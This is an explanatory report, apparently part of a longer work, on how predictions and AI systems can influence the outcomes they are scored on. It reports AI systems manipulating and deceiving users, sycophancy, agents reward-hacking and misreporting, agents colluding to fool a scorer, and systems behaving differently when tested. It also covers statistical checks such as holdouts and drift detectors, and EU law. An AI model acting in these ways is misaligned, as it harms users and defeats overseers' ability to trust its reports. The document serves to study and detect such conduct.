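| A user asks a political question | Agree strongly with the user's view, however extreme |

Harmful behavior appeared in all four settings within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued. The original model had behaved acceptably in most conversations, so the training caused the harmful behavior. The researchers found the same effect in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

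The case of the undecided users is the closest parallel to a steered outcome, because the model changed what they did, they enjoyed the result in the short run, and their later ratings went up. The researchers call this setting unrealistic. In the case of the failed booking, the model changed only what the user believed had happened.

Most people would give a bad rating to a chatbot that encouraged them to take drugs, so the researchers repeated the first setting with only 2% of users open to this kind of manipulation. Out of 1,000 users, 20 would then reward encouragement and 980 would reward sound advice. A model would get 980 good ratings by giving everyone sound advice and 20 by encouraging everyone, but it could get all 1,000 if it could tell the two groups apart and answer each accordingly.

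The trained model used cues about each user's character to distinguish susceptible users from everyone else. It encouraged the susceptible users and gave the others appropriate advice, even when the descriptions of susceptible users didn't call them gullible. On standard tests of flattery and toxic language, it looked no worse than the original model, because the tests contained few of the cues that set off its harmful behavior.

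Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither worked well. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harm in the therapy-like conversations but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which made it look safer than it was. They then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. That helped in some settings, but in the booking conversations the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of them, which the filter was worse at recognizing.

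This is strong evidence that rewarding a model for good ratings can produce manipulation. No real users took part, so it doesn't show how often they would reward manipulation. The researchers cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, which found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions.

It is less clear whether the model planned its manipulation. The researchers let one trained model reason privately in writing before replying. Its reasoning almost always defended harmful replies as good for the user, and it often showed a willingness to deceive people for their supposed benefit. Openly harmful motives were rare. But the model had learned the behavior without written reasoning, and other research has found that such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply. The model may have been justifying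 a learned habit rather than describing a plan.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Similar behavior reached real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it reported that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that adding the ratings, along with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

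Ratings also helped the update pass its review. Before the release, OpenAI tried the new version on a small number of users and measured their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. Those users seemed to like it. A model that has learned to please raters will naturally do well in a trial that measures whether it pleases them. Most of OpenAI's other pre-release tests also looked good, but none was designed to detect flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the good results from users.

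The episode is much more realistic than the simulated conversations, but it is weaker evidence about cause because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, and it presented its explanation as an early assessment. The ratings probably contributed to the flattery, but OpenAI's account doesn't separate their effect from the effects of the other changes. Nothing in the account suggests that the model planned to influence its ratings.

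### Changing the world and changing the record

An AI agent can use software, edit files and send messages, so it has more ways to improve its score than a chatbot does. Suppose a company asks an agent to make customers happier and scores it on a monthly survey. The agent could resolve complaints, as the company intended. It could also delete the bad survey replies, which would raise the score without making customers happier. Or it could send gifts to the few customers who are about to take the survey. Their replies would be sincere, but the survey would no longer show how customers in general feel.

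Researchers usually call it *reward hacking* when an agent gets a good score without doing the task as intended. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched on December 1, 2026, measures how often agents do this. Its testers ran 20 models on 25 scenarios and calculated the share of runs in which each model cheated. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports these results:

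| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The small differences near the top mean little, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. All the models faced the same scenarios, so the gap shows that making agents capable doesn't inevitably make them cheat often. The percentages apply to these 25 scenarios and don't measure how often an agent would cheat in ordinary office work.

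Besides changes to the record, Gray Swan counts it as cheating when an agent reaches a goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one case Faisal describes, an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and reported nothing. The space was free, so the record was correct, but the agent had done damage to free it.

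There are also reports from outside laboratories. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An automatic classifier labeled 87 of them as describing faked measurements and 45 as describing tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the complaints or knows how many tasks went well, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents do either.

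### Did the agents mean to cheat?

Agents sometimes cheat because of how their instructions are worded, and a count of cheating doesn't show that. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra model that a test would measure its ability to play chess. In all 20 games, the model secretly consulted a chess engine, a program that plays far better than people do. It won 19 games and drew the other. Hoang then added a definition that limited "your own ability" to the model's own knowledge and reasoning. Astra didn't use the engine in any of the next five games.

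The model may have honestly counted the available tools as part of its ability, although that doesn't explain why it never mentioned the engine in its final answers. Either way, one paragraph of instructions reduced the measured cheating rate from 100% to zero.

Unclear rules can't explain every case. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models cybersecurity tests with a defined scope and did not prompt any of them to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took those actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself. AISI used an automatic monitor that misses some cheating, so it treats its figures as minimums.

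The strongest evidence of planning comes from an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents, investigated it with help from a researcher at Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had worked together for days on ways to fool the automatic scorer of a cybersecurity test, and that this effort grew into an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

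Some agents put their own task at risk by running experiments to gather information for the group, which a habit of taking easy shortcuts would not readily produce. The agents also did extra work because of a false belief about what the scorer would check. The real scorer gave them no reason to do that work, which helps to show that their expectations guided them. This is good evidence that they planned to change the record, but it is little evidence of how often agents make such plans, because investigators study incidents like this when something has gone badly wrong.

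Cheating can also spread from one agent to another without any plan or retraining. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Sumer Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents knew that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated.

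Most agents copied the cheat even when it was marked as rejected. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again when they moved to a different problem with no earlier submissions to look at, compared with 32% of those that had seen none.

Vaid controlled what each agent saw and could therefore establish that exposure to other agents' cheating caused agents to cheat. This feedback loop runs much faster than retraining because one agent's output becomes part of the next agent's instructions within minutes. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

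### Why cheating on a task is different from steering an outcome

An agent that fools its scorer and a forecaster that makes its own prediction come true both improve their scores without doing the job better. Both depend on someone treating the score as a measure of quality. A developer who finds that a model often cheats therefore has reason to be careful about letting it forecast events it can affect.

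Falsifying a record leaves different traces from changing the outcome it records. Suppose an AI system predicts that a shop will sell 500 coats, and the shop would sell 400 without the forecast. If the system edits the sales log to show 500, a count of the remaining stock will show that the log is false. If the shop's manager instead reads the forecast, spends more on advertising and sells 500, the log is true and a stock count will only confirm the prediction.

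Cheating on a task also usually breaks a rule, or at least defeats the obvious purpose of the request. But a forecaster may influence the outcome without breaking any rule, just by answering the question, because people often ask for a forecast so they can act on it.

The abilities differ too. To tamper with a test, an agent has to understand software that it can often inspect and try out repeatedly. To steer an outcome deliberately, a forecaster has to predict how people will react to its forecast, perhaps months later and with no second attempt. An agent could be good at one and poor at the other. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% therefore doesn't prove that it would forecast honestly if its forecasts moved markets, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of 62.8% isn't evidence that it has ever steered an outcome it predicted.

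### Forecasters and traders

AI systems now have more opportunities to affect the events they are scored on. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* that the investing app Public now lets its customers' AI agents trade such contracts. The agents can also use the market's prices as a signal when managing other investments.

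A trader seeking profit wants one particular result, while a forecaster scored on squared error can gain by making an event more predictable in either direction. Suppose an agent buys 10,000 contracts at 40 cents each, and each pays a dollar if a company announces a merger this month. The agent gains $6,000 if the company makes the announcement and loses $4,000 if it doesn't, so the agent has a reason to make the announcement more likely, for instance by spreading a rumor that forces the company to respond.

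A limited search of news and research in December 2026 found no case in which an AI forecaster or trading agent had affected the event it was scored on. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened. An outsider who sees an event follow a large trade can't easily tell whether the trader caused it, knew about it in advance or guessed well.

Current tests would not reveal such steering either. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) tests trading agents by replaying old market data. This makes comparisons fair because every agent faces the same history, but agents can't influence events that are already over. An agent that would spread a rumor to protect its investment would score the same as one that would not.

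Many well-known prediction-market contracts concern elections or central bank decisions, which one small trader can hardly influence. The risk of influence is greater for an event that depends on a few people who watch the market, such as a chief executive mentioning a certain word in a speech.

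## Which checks can tell foresight from influence?

Hospitals run many blood tests whose results a doctor could have guessed. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, trained models to identify such tests in advance, using records of three common blood tests at Stanford from 2015 to 2020. They then simulated a hospital that advises doctors to cancel a test whenever the model predicts its result with near certainty. The models' measured AUC fell by up to 20%, although the models had not changed, because the easily predicted tests were no longer run and only the harder ones were left for scoring. A hospital that relied on the measured AUC might discard a model that still worked.

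### Recovering the blood-test model's true accuracy

Suppose doctors order 1,000 blood tests and a model predicts each result. The model assigns very high confidence to 600 of its predictions, and 95% of those are right. Of the other 400, 60% are right. If doctors cancel the 600 tests, the hospital will see results only for the 400. Corbin and colleagues propose withholding the model's advice in a small random share of cases, so that some of the 600 tests still go ahead. If the hospital withholds 5% of the advice, doctors run 30 of those tests, and each one counts as 20 when the hospital calculates the model's accuracy.

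| Results used | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 tests | (570 + 240) / 1,000 | 81% |
| The 400 uncertain tests only | 240 / 400 | 60% |
| The 400, plus 30 with the advice withheld | (28.5 + 240) / 430 | 62% |
| The same 430, with each of the 30 counted as 20 | (570 + 240) / 1,000 | 81% |

(The 28.5 is the average number of correct predictions among the 30.) In the Stanford simulations, this kind of weighting recovered the true AUC on average, no matter how small the withheld share was, but the estimates became noisier as the share shrank. With 5% withheld in the example, one more wrong prediction among the 30 lowers the estimate by 2 points. With 1% withheld, there would be only six predictions instead of 30, and one more wrong prediction would lower the estimate by 10 points.

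Doctors will sometimes ignore the advice and run the test anyway. Corbin and colleagues leave those results out, because the doctors' reasons may not be in the patient's file. The hospital itself sets the probability of withholding advice, so it doesn't need to guess anyone's reasons.

Calibration can give an early hint of the problem. In a separate simulation, Corbin and colleagues used an invented model that was perfectly calibrated and had an AUC of 0.84. Its measured AUC was 0.68 when mostly hard cases had recorded outcomes and 0.91 when mostly easy ones did, but its calibration looked correct both times. When the outcome itself affected whether a case was recorded, the AUC stayed at 0.84 but the calibration looked wrong. So if a model's AUC falls while its calibration holds steady, a monitoring team should check for missing outcomes before concluding that the model has gotten worse.

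The blood tests are a case of selection. Other checks work better for influence, where the prediction changes the outcome, or for detection, where it changes how closely people look for the outcome.

| Check | Selection | Influence | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding predictions at random | Yes, if withheld cases get outcomes | Yes | Finds a difference but not its cause |
| Measuring outcomes blind | No | No | Yes, if everyone has the same chance of being measured |
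| Comparing cases near a cut-off | No | Yes, near the cut-off | Finds a difference but not its cause |
| Storing predictions | Shows where outcomes are missing | Only with further assumptions | No |
| Drift detectors | Some changes in which cases arrive | Sometimes | No |

### Withholding predictions at random

In a holdout, the system makes and stores a prediction for every case, and a lottery then decides whether anybody sees it. The outcomes of the withheld cases show how good the model's foresight is. The difference between the two groups' outcomes shows how much the predictions influence them. If a lender's model gives a group of borrowers a 30% risk of default, the possible results include these:

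| Defaults, prediction withheld | Defaults, prediction shown | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | Good foresight, no visible influence |
| 20% | 30% | The prediction made itself true |
| 30% | 15% | Good foresight, and the lender's response prevented defaults |
| 20% | 20% | A poor prediction, no visible influence |

Ordinary monitoring uses only the middle column, in which the first two rows are identical.

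Hiding a score doesn't by itself fill in missing outcomes. If a loan officer who can't see the score refuses the applicant anyway, the lender still can't observe whether the applicant would have repaid. The Dane County trial could only bound some of its comparisons for the same reason. To detect selection, the lender has to make some of the loans at random.

A holdout can also understate influence. Doctors who have seen hundreds of alerts may learn which symptoms to look for, and so treat patients better even when the alert is withheld. Outcomes in the two groups then become more alike, and the comparison misses part of the alerts' effect.

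### How many cases a holdout needs

The usual standard for a trial is a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and an 80% chance of noticing a difference of the stated size. With outcome rates p₁ and p₂, the number of cases needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Telling a 12% rate from a 10% rate requires 7.85 × (0.1056 + 0.09) / 0.0004, or about 3,800, cases in each group.

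| Rates to tell apart | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,800 |
| 10% and 11% | 14,700 |
| 1% and 1.2% | 42,700 |
| 0.1% and 0.12% | 431,000 |

In the last two rows the rate of harm rises by a fifth, as it does from 10% to 12%, but the holdout has to be about ten times larger each time the outcome becomes ten times rarer. A run of good results is also weak reassurance. Even if none of 300 patients dies, the true death rate could be as high as 1%.

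Small deployments have the same difficulty. A hospital whose model flags 2,000 patients a year could collect the 7,700 cases it needs in a little under four years if it withheld half the alerts. If it withheld only 5%, it would need about 2,200 cases without alerts and 41,100 with them. That would take almost 22 years, and the hospital would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

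Randomizing only the patients the model flags saves the most time. Suppose a model flags 10% of patients, and its alerts cut their rate of shock from 30% to 10%. The other 90% have a rate of 5% either way. If the hospital randomizes all its patients, it is comparing overall rates of 7.5% and 5.5% and needs about 4,800 people. If it randomizes only the flagged patients, it needs about 120, which it will find among 1,200 admissions. To do this, the model must make its predictions before patients are randomized, including the predictions nobody will see.

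### Measuring outcomes without seeing the prediction

If doctors scan more of the patients whose alerts they see, closer attention can look like a real effect even in a large holdout. Suppose there are 200 flagged patients and 1,000 unflagged ones, with clots in 6% of each group. Doctors scan all the flagged patients and find 12 clots, then scan a tenth of the others and find 6. The hospital's records now show clots in 6% of the flagged patients and 0.6% of the rest, so a worthless model appears to have identified a group at ten times the risk. Scanning 300 unflagged patients chosen at random would expose the error, because the hospital would find about 18 clots, the same 6% rate as in the flagged group.

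The person who reads the scans should not know what the model predicted, because a reader who expects a clot may be quicker to see one in a blurred image. But blinding the reader is not enough. If a blinded expert reads only the scans that doctors chose to order, the flagged patients will still have more clots on record. Everyone needs the same chance of a scan. (Deaths are simpler, since hospitals seldom overlook them and a death rarely leaves room for interpretation.)

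Blind measurement establishes what happened but not why, so it would not show that the shop sold 500 coats because of its own forecast. It also can't help with selection, because a refused applicant has no repayment to measure.

### Comparing cases on either side of a cut-off

An organization that won't run a lottery may already have something close to one if it uses a cut-off to make decisions. If a lender charges a higher interest rate to everyone with a predicted default risk of 20% or more, applicants at 19.9% and 20.1% are nearly identical but pay different rates. If defaults jump from 18% just below the cut-off to 24% just above it, the higher rate is the likely cause of the extra six points. Economists call comparing outcomes just above and below a cut-off *regression discontinuity*.

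Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang explain in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that comparing applicants just above and just below the cut-off works only if everything else changes smoothly across it. This condition fails if the lender also offers smaller loans above 20%, or if brokers learn where the cut-off is and adjust their clients' figures to get below it.

The result applies only to people near the cut-off. Extending it to an applicant with a 60% risk means assuming that the higher rate adds as many defaults there as it does at 20%. Few cases are close enough to the cut-off to be useful. With 400 borrowers just below it and 400 just above, a lender could reliably detect a rise in the default rate from 10% to about 17%, but not a smaller one. If the lender refuses everyone above the cut-off instead of charging them more, there are no outcomes on that side to compare.

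### What stored predictions can settle

All of these checks require a saved record of the predictions. A useful log contains each prediction, the model version, whether anyone saw the prediction, what they decided, and the probability of that decision if chance played a part. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that the standard datasets for testing models rarely include the predictions people acted on.

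A log of people's features, the predictions made about them and their outcomes may be enough to measure the predictions' influence. An analyst trains a second model to predict the outcome from a person's features and the stored prediction together, then calculates what the model's output would be if the stored prediction had been different.

Most logs can't be used to tell foresight from influence, because an ordinary model always gives the same prediction to people with the same features. Suppose x is a borrower's debts, the lender's prediction equals x, and the records show average losses of 5x. Debts might cause all of the loss, or they might cause 2x while the lender's reaction to the prediction causes the other 3x. Both explanations fit the records equally well, but if the lender started predicting zero for everyone, losses would be 5x under the first and 2x under the second. Mendler-Dünner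 and colleagues prove that no amount of data from a model of this kind can separate the two effects without further assumptions.

A lender can separate foresight from influence by adding a little random noise to its predictions. Borrowers with the same debts then get different predictions, and the analyst can compare their outcomes. In experiments that combined US census data with simulated influence, small amounts of noise were enough. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues write that regulation prevents lenders from assigning interest rates at random, although a South African lender did so in Karlan and Zinman's experiment.

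The prediction's influence can sometimes be measured without randomness if the prediction rule is more complicated than the world it describes. For example, a lender might predict losses of x² + x from debts x, when the direct effect of debts on losses is known to be linear. If losses turn out to be 5x + 3x², the squared term can only have come through the prediction, so the prediction contributes 3(x² + x) and debts contribute the remaining 2x. This method depends on knowing that the direct effect is linear, because if it were curved, the analyst would wrongly attribute that curve to the prediction.

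The experiments also show that the second model made larger errors with the stored predictions than without them when neither randomness nor any other suitable condition was present.

### Estimating risk as if the system were absent

A hospital with a good warning system still needs to know which patients would be in danger without it. Retraining the system on the hospital's own records can hide those patients, as with the patients whom doctors took off the risky drug. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) describes a simulation in which warnings cut the rate of bad outcomes from about half to about 3%, and retraining then raised it back to about half.

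Their solution is to record what people would have done without the prediction:

1. The doctor examines the patient and writes down the treatment they intend to give.
2. The system shows its prediction, and the doctor makes the real decision.
3. An analyst estimates from the records how similar patients fare with and without treatment.
4. The analyst applies those estimates to the intended treatments.

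In a hypothetical example, a model flags 100 patients as likely to go into shock. Their doctors intended to treat 20 of them but treated 80 after seeing the warning. Of the 80 treated patients, 8 went into shock (10%), as did 8 of the 20 untreated patients (40%). At these rates, the doctors' original plans would have led to about 2 cases among 20 treated patients and 32 among 80 untreated ones. Only 16% of the patients actually went into shock, but a new model should learn the estimated risk without the system, which is 34%.

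The method's great attraction is that nobody has to go without a warning. But it relies on the records containing every fact that affected both the treatment and the outcome. If the doctors left those 20 patients untreated because they looked well in some way the file doesn't mention, the other patients would have done worse than those 20 without treatment, and the true figure is above 34%. Doctors who know a prediction is coming may also give little thought to the plan they write down before seeing it.

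The same method can test a new model before its release. The analyst shows doctors the model's predictions and records what they would do, while another doctor decides the patient's care. In the simulation, this test showed that the retrained model would raise the rate of bad outcomes by 47 percentage points.

### Detectors for self-caused drift

Many companies run software that raises an alarm when it detects *drift*, a change in incoming data. The usual detectors can't tell whether the model caused the change. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector called CheckerBoard that tries to. It sorts cases into groups by some feature and gives each group a fixed prediction, regardless of the real model's output. It then swaps the groups' predictions at set intervals. If more cases of a certain kind arrive whenever they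 get a particular prediction, the predictions are probably the cause, since an outside influence such as a recession is unlikely to reverse with every swap.

The researchers tested CheckerBoard on simulated streams of 100,000 cases. It usually found strong feedback loops and handled most changes with other causes well. A standard detector that monitors for rising error missed every loop, because these loops lowered the error by making the predictions come true. Another standard detector, which monitors the data instead of the error, sometimes did better than CheckerBoard but could not identify the cause of a change.

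These results don't yet justify relying on CheckerBoard. In some experiments, it raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs, although its statistical test was set to allow 1%. On credit card data in which only 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent, it detected no loop, however strong. It also has to find a loop early, because once retraining has settled, as with the video platform's forecast of 20 hours, there is no drift left to detect. Because it counts arriving cases, it could miss a prediction that changes an outcome directly without changing who turns up later, as when a borrower predicted to default is charged a higher interest rate and defaults because of it. Gower-Winter and colleagues had no real data with a known loop to test it on, and they acknowledge that anyone who uses it must deliberately misclassify some real cases.

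### When the system can recognize the test

All these checks depend on the system treating test cases like any others. It might treat them differently even without any intention to deceive. If a hospital withholds alerts only at night and the model uses the time of day as a feature, a retrained version may learn to make different predictions at night. A good record on the withheld cases would then be weak evidence that the predictions doctors see are accurate.

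A more capable system might deliberately forecast honestly when nobody will read the answer and steer the outcome when somebody will. The best protection is to have a separate program store each forecast before it draws the lot that decides whether anyone will read it. Oracles rewarded only for hidden answers also depend on the system not knowing in advance which answers will be hidden. The read and unread forecasts should differ only by chance, so a clear difference between the two groups is a warning that the system has found out which forecasts will be read.

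Blinding doctors is harder, because they can tell when no alert has arrived. A doctor who receives none may examine the patient more carefully or assume that the patient is safe. The hospital can prevent that assumption by telling doctors that it withholds some alerts. It can fully blind the staff who measure outcomes, and it should keep the list of withheld cases from them.

Hiding the lottery achieves little if the system can affect the outcome in other ways. An AI agent that forecasts defaults and also sends borrowers their payment reminders could stop sending reminders to both groups. Defaults would then rise to match the forecast in both groups, and comparing them would show no influence. During the test, the forecaster should therefore have no other way to affect the outcome, or only ways that the testers control and record.

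Giving the system access to the outcome data is even more dangerous, because every check depends on those data. If a holdout has 3,800 cases in each group, with bad outcomes in 10% of one group and 12% of the other, the groups differ by 76 bad outcomes. Changing 76 of the 7,600 records would erase that difference. The agents that worked together to fool a cybersecurity test at OpenAI show that this is a practical concern. An organization can give a separate team or company custody of the outcomes, prevent the system from editing or deleting them, and check a random sample against an independent source such as bank statements or a register of deaths.

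Watching how a system behaves or reasons is a weaker substitute for these limits, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that advanced AI models are becoming harder to monitor. Most of these precautions would be excessive for a simple credit-scoring formula with no access to anything, for which a secure lottery and a complete log should be enough.

### What the law requires

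The European Union's AI Act explicitly addresses feedback loops in its requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI in regulated products such as medical devices and AI for listed purposes such as credit scoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must remove, or at least minimize, the risk that biased outputs will affect the data the system later takes in, and must take measures against any loops that remain.

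The clause covers only systems that continue to learn after release. The radiotherapy center's original model never changed, so the clause would not cover it, even though 20 patients died because of the model. It is less clear whether the clause covers a lender that replaces its model every year with one trained on the latest loans. The clause also doesn't require a holdout or any other estimate of what would have happened without the system.

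Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lives. A regulator who judged this by AUC could reach the wrong conclusion, because AUC falls when a sepsis alarm prevents shock but rises for the radiotherapy model. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal problems with the article's rules on robustness and cybersecurity, subjects they say earlier research had paid little attention to.

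Companies that provide high-risk systems must also "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime, in the wording on activeMind.legal's *Article 72* page. According to the recital on the AI Act Explorer, an online edition of the law, this monitoring should help providers deal with risks from systems that keep learning. But the European Commission's *Article 72* page shows that the duty does not cover sensitive operational data from law enforcement agencies, which an auditor may need to find a feedback loop in policing.

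The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the rules in July 2026, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The current dates are as follows:

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Monitoring duty (Article 72) | Applies since August 2, 2026 |
| Official guidance on monitoring plans | Due by September 2, 2027 |
| Feedback-loop clause, for listed uses such as credit scoring | Applies from December 2, 2027 |
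| Feedback-loop clause, for AI in regulated products | Applies from August 2, 2028 |

The regulation did not postpone Article 72, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* page lists its monitoring duty as already in force for AI in regulated products. But the monitoring is meant to check compliance with requirements that include Article 15, and those don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had been published.

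Systems already on the market when the postponed rules take effect will be subject to them only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. The clause could cover more existing feedback loops if routine retraining counts as a significant change.

Medical devices and bank models have had monitoring rules for longer. EU law already requires device makers to plan how they will collect data on their products after sale, and Article 72 lets them build on those plans. In the United States, a 2021 review cited by Boeken and colleagues found that most evaluations of the medical AI devices approved between 2015 and 2020 took place before deployment, and hardly any after. The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk told banks to compare their models' forecasts with actual outcomes. That comparison can catch a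 model whose forecasts are wrong. But the model that gave 100 borrowers a 30% risk, and led the bank to charge them more, would pass because 30 of them defaulted.

### Is it fair to withhold a useful prediction?

Boeken and colleagues write that experiments with such systems are often neither desirable nor ethical when the stakes are high. For example, if an alert lowers the rate of a serious harm from 12% to 10%, withholding the alert from 3,800 patients means about 76 of them suffer a harm it would have prevented.

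But before the trial, nobody knows that the alert helps. The radiotherapy center's doctors believed in their model too, and their patients would have been better off in the group whose predictions were withheld. When informed people disagree about whether a system does more good than harm, assigning it by lottery is at least as fair to patients as giving it to everyone. The lottery becomes much harder to defend once good evidence shows a benefit, so the organizers should decide in advance what result will end the trial.

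A small permanent holdout is hard to justify at a single hospital. If the hospital with 2,000 flagged patients a year kept withholding 5% of alerts to check that the model still works, 100 patients would go without an alert each year, leading to about two preventable harms. The check would take almost 22 years to give an answer. Fifty such hospitals that pooled their results could have the answer in a little over five months, and then stop or reduce the withholding.

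The harm from withholding a prediction also varies widely. If a doctor doesn't get advice to cancel a blood test, the patient has an unnecessary needle stick, but if a doctor doesn't get a warning of shock, the patient might die. Even a fairly large holdout seems acceptable for the blood test advice, but a hospital with good evidence that the shock warning helps should prefer to record doctors' intentions first and accept a less certain estimate.

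CheckerBoard is open to a more serious objection than any holdout, because it replaces some predictions with ones that may be false. When an alert is withheld, the patient still gets the doctor's ordinary judgment, but a false all-clear could persuade the doctor to ignore that judgment.
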